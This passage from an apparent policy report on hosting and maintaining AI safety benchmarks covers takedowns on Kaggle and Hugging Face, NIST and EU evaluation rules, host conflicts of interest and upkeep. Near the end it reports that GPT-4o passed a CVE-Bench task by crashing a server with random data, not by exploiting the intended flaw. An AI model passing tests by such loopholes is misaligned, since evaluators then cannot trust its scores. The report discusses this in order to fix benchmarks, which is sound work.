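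Kaggle's known removals mostly concern rights and privacy. Packt's *Legal caveats* recounts that Kaggle took down a collection of Tinder profile pictures in 2017. Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement* describes a set of medical images that a researcher named Barnett had called "scientific nonsense". Kaggle did not remove the set when he complained about its quality, but did so months later after a copyright complaint. Kaggle said it removes datasets that violate its community guidelines, including those on intellectual property, but did not answer a question about how it informs a dataset's users.

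If a safety benchmark has faulty labels, the host will probably leave it online, as happened with the stroke dataset. *Lost in Translation*, a position paper on Kaggle datasets for detecting network intrusions, also finds severe problems with records of where the data came from.

Kaggle hosted OpenAI's red-teaming challenge, which required entrants to upload prompts that made a model misbehave, so Kaggle evidently doesn't reject all attack material. But that was an organised competition with a sponsor. An independent group can't assume it would get the same treatment and should ask Kaggle before uploading harmful outputs.

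There is no well-documented case of Kaggle or Hugging Face deleting a safety benchmark because its contents were dangerous. JailbreakBench's harmful responses stayed online without a warning. The hosts may consider such files acceptable, nobody may have complained, or the hosts may remove files without announcing it. A public log of removals, with reasons, would distinguish these explanations.

Deleting material from one host doesn't stop it from circulating. When Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models of real people, its users organised to copy them to Hugging Face. 404 Media reported the result in *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. A popular set of jailbreaks could move the same way.

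### NIST and the European Union

NIST published *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (AI 800-2) as a draft for public comment in January 2026. It covers choosing a benchmark that fits the purpose of the evaluation, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. The guidance is voluntary and would remain so once finalised. It would bind a model developer or the Refusal-500 group only if a government department or a customer wrote it into a contract.

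The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is voluntary, but developers sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is legally binding. Its safety chapter applies to the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a report on each such model, with its evaluation results and enough detail to judge them. The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the office asks. Signatories also publish a summary where this is needed to assess or reduce the risks, and may leave out details that would weaken their safeguards.

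These duties fall on the model's provider. Publishing a benchmark does not make a university group a provider, and the code doesn't require the group to write a dataset card, correct its labels or restrict access to its files. The group still has to obey ordinary law on copyright, privacy, export controls and dangerous material.

The code can affect a benchmark's owner indirectly. If a developer used Lab-100 in its report to the AI Office, the five random samples would contain real questions and answers. The group's agreement with the developer therefore has to permit that disclosure and specify how to send the samples securely. If the agreement forbade all sharing, the developer could not use the test in its report.

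### Hosts that also make models

Google owns Kaggle and develops models that Kaggle tests. NVIDIA, which releases the Nemotron models, confirmed on 3 September 2026 that it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn and promises to leave it open*. NVIDIA helped develop Model Risk Bench, and its models are tested on the suite. After the purchase, it would also own the site where many people download the suite and the models.

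A promise to keep Hugging Face open to every developer is welcome, but the site could still favour one of them in search results, in the choice of approved benchmarks for Community Evals or in decisions about complaints. NVIDIA does have a commercial reason to be fair, since it sells chips to many of the companies whose models are on the site. More specific promises would be easier to check, such as published ranking rules, an outside audit and a ban on NVIDIA's model developers reading private repositories.

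A group that stores its held-out items in a private Kaggle dataset is keeping them with a host owned by Google, which makes some of the models under test. The same will be true of Hugging Face once NVIDIA owns it. No public evidence shows that either host has misused such access. The group can avoid having to trust either host by encrypting the files before uploading them and keeping the key elsewhere, or by using its university's own servers.

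Bias in the scores would be easier to detect. An independent laboratory could rerun a Kaggle benchmark with the published settings and compare the differences between the two sets of scores. Suppose Kaggle's scores for nine models from other companies are on average 0.1 points higher than the laboratory's, and its scores for three Google models are 2.5 points higher. If the differences for single models have a standard deviation of 0.8 points, then:

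excess advantage = 2.5 − 0.1 = 2.4 points

standard error = 0.8 × √(1/9 + 1/3) ≈ 0.53 points

An excess of 4.5 standard errors would be hard to attribute to chance, but it wouldn't prove intent, because a setting that Kaggle chose for good reasons might happen to suit Google's models. In the dispute over compaction, a laboratory got a much better score by using a feature Kaggle had left off, which shows how easily a choice of settings can help or hurt one company. Kaggle could reduce suspicion by letting outsiders comment on the settings before it runs any models.

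Judging decisions about content requires different evidence, namely how often the host removes, gates or delays benchmarks on which its owner's models do badly, compared with similar benchmarks on which a rival's do badly. Outsiders can't calculate either rate without a record of complaints and decisions. One deleted dataset would prove little, as would a leaderboard with the owner's model at the top, since that model may simply be good.

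Authors can protect themselves without waiting for such a record by putting a second copy on Harvard Dataverse, which a university runs. That copy would keep the benchmark available if a commercial host changed its terms. Dataverse accepts up to a terabyte per dataset, far more than a file of text requests needs.

### Maintenance after publication

Storage on these hosts is free or cheap, but someone has to maintain the release. The group might spend 40 hours a year on corrections, a yearly clean run of the code and a check of the judge model, in addition to about 67 hours on access requests for Refusal-500. That adds up to nearly three working weeks a year, and the student who wrote the code may have graduated.

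NeurIPS expects datasets to remain available for the long term, but it doesn't require authors to correct labels or update dependencies after publication, and it doesn't pay for this work. Researchers also have little career incentive to do it, since benchmarks with better code aren't adopted more widely and creating a new benchmark gives them a new paper. The renamed track could help a little, because researchers can now publish audits, reproductions and improvements to existing tests at a leading conference.

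Large users sometimes help find and fix problems in benchmarks. CAISI runs its own non-public version of CVE-Bench, with some of the public tasks and some private ones, and found that models were passing tasks without exploiting the intended flaw. In one case, GPT-4o was supposed to trap a server in an endless loop with a specially crafted request, but it crashed the server by flooding it with random data. CVE-Bench's developers closed several such loopholes in their new version, and CAISI planned to adopt the changes. The UK AI Security Institute does similar work by maintaining its own versions of other people's tests in Inspect Evals.

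This arrangement works best for benchmarks that a government or a large company already needs. A test of fraud in a less common language may have no such user. Model developers could pay for its upkeep, but they would be funding a test of their own products. A pooled fund, in which no single developer chooses the projects, would be safer than direct payments. Research funders could also include money for maintenance in the original grant, which would cost far less than paying another team to build a replacement.

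The group should name a maintainer on the card and state a support period, for example "corrections until December 2028, then archived". When the period ends, it can hand the repository to another team or close the leaderboard with a dated notice. It must also decide what happens to the manual gate, because if nobody is left to approve requests, researchers will lose access to the files even though the page is still online.
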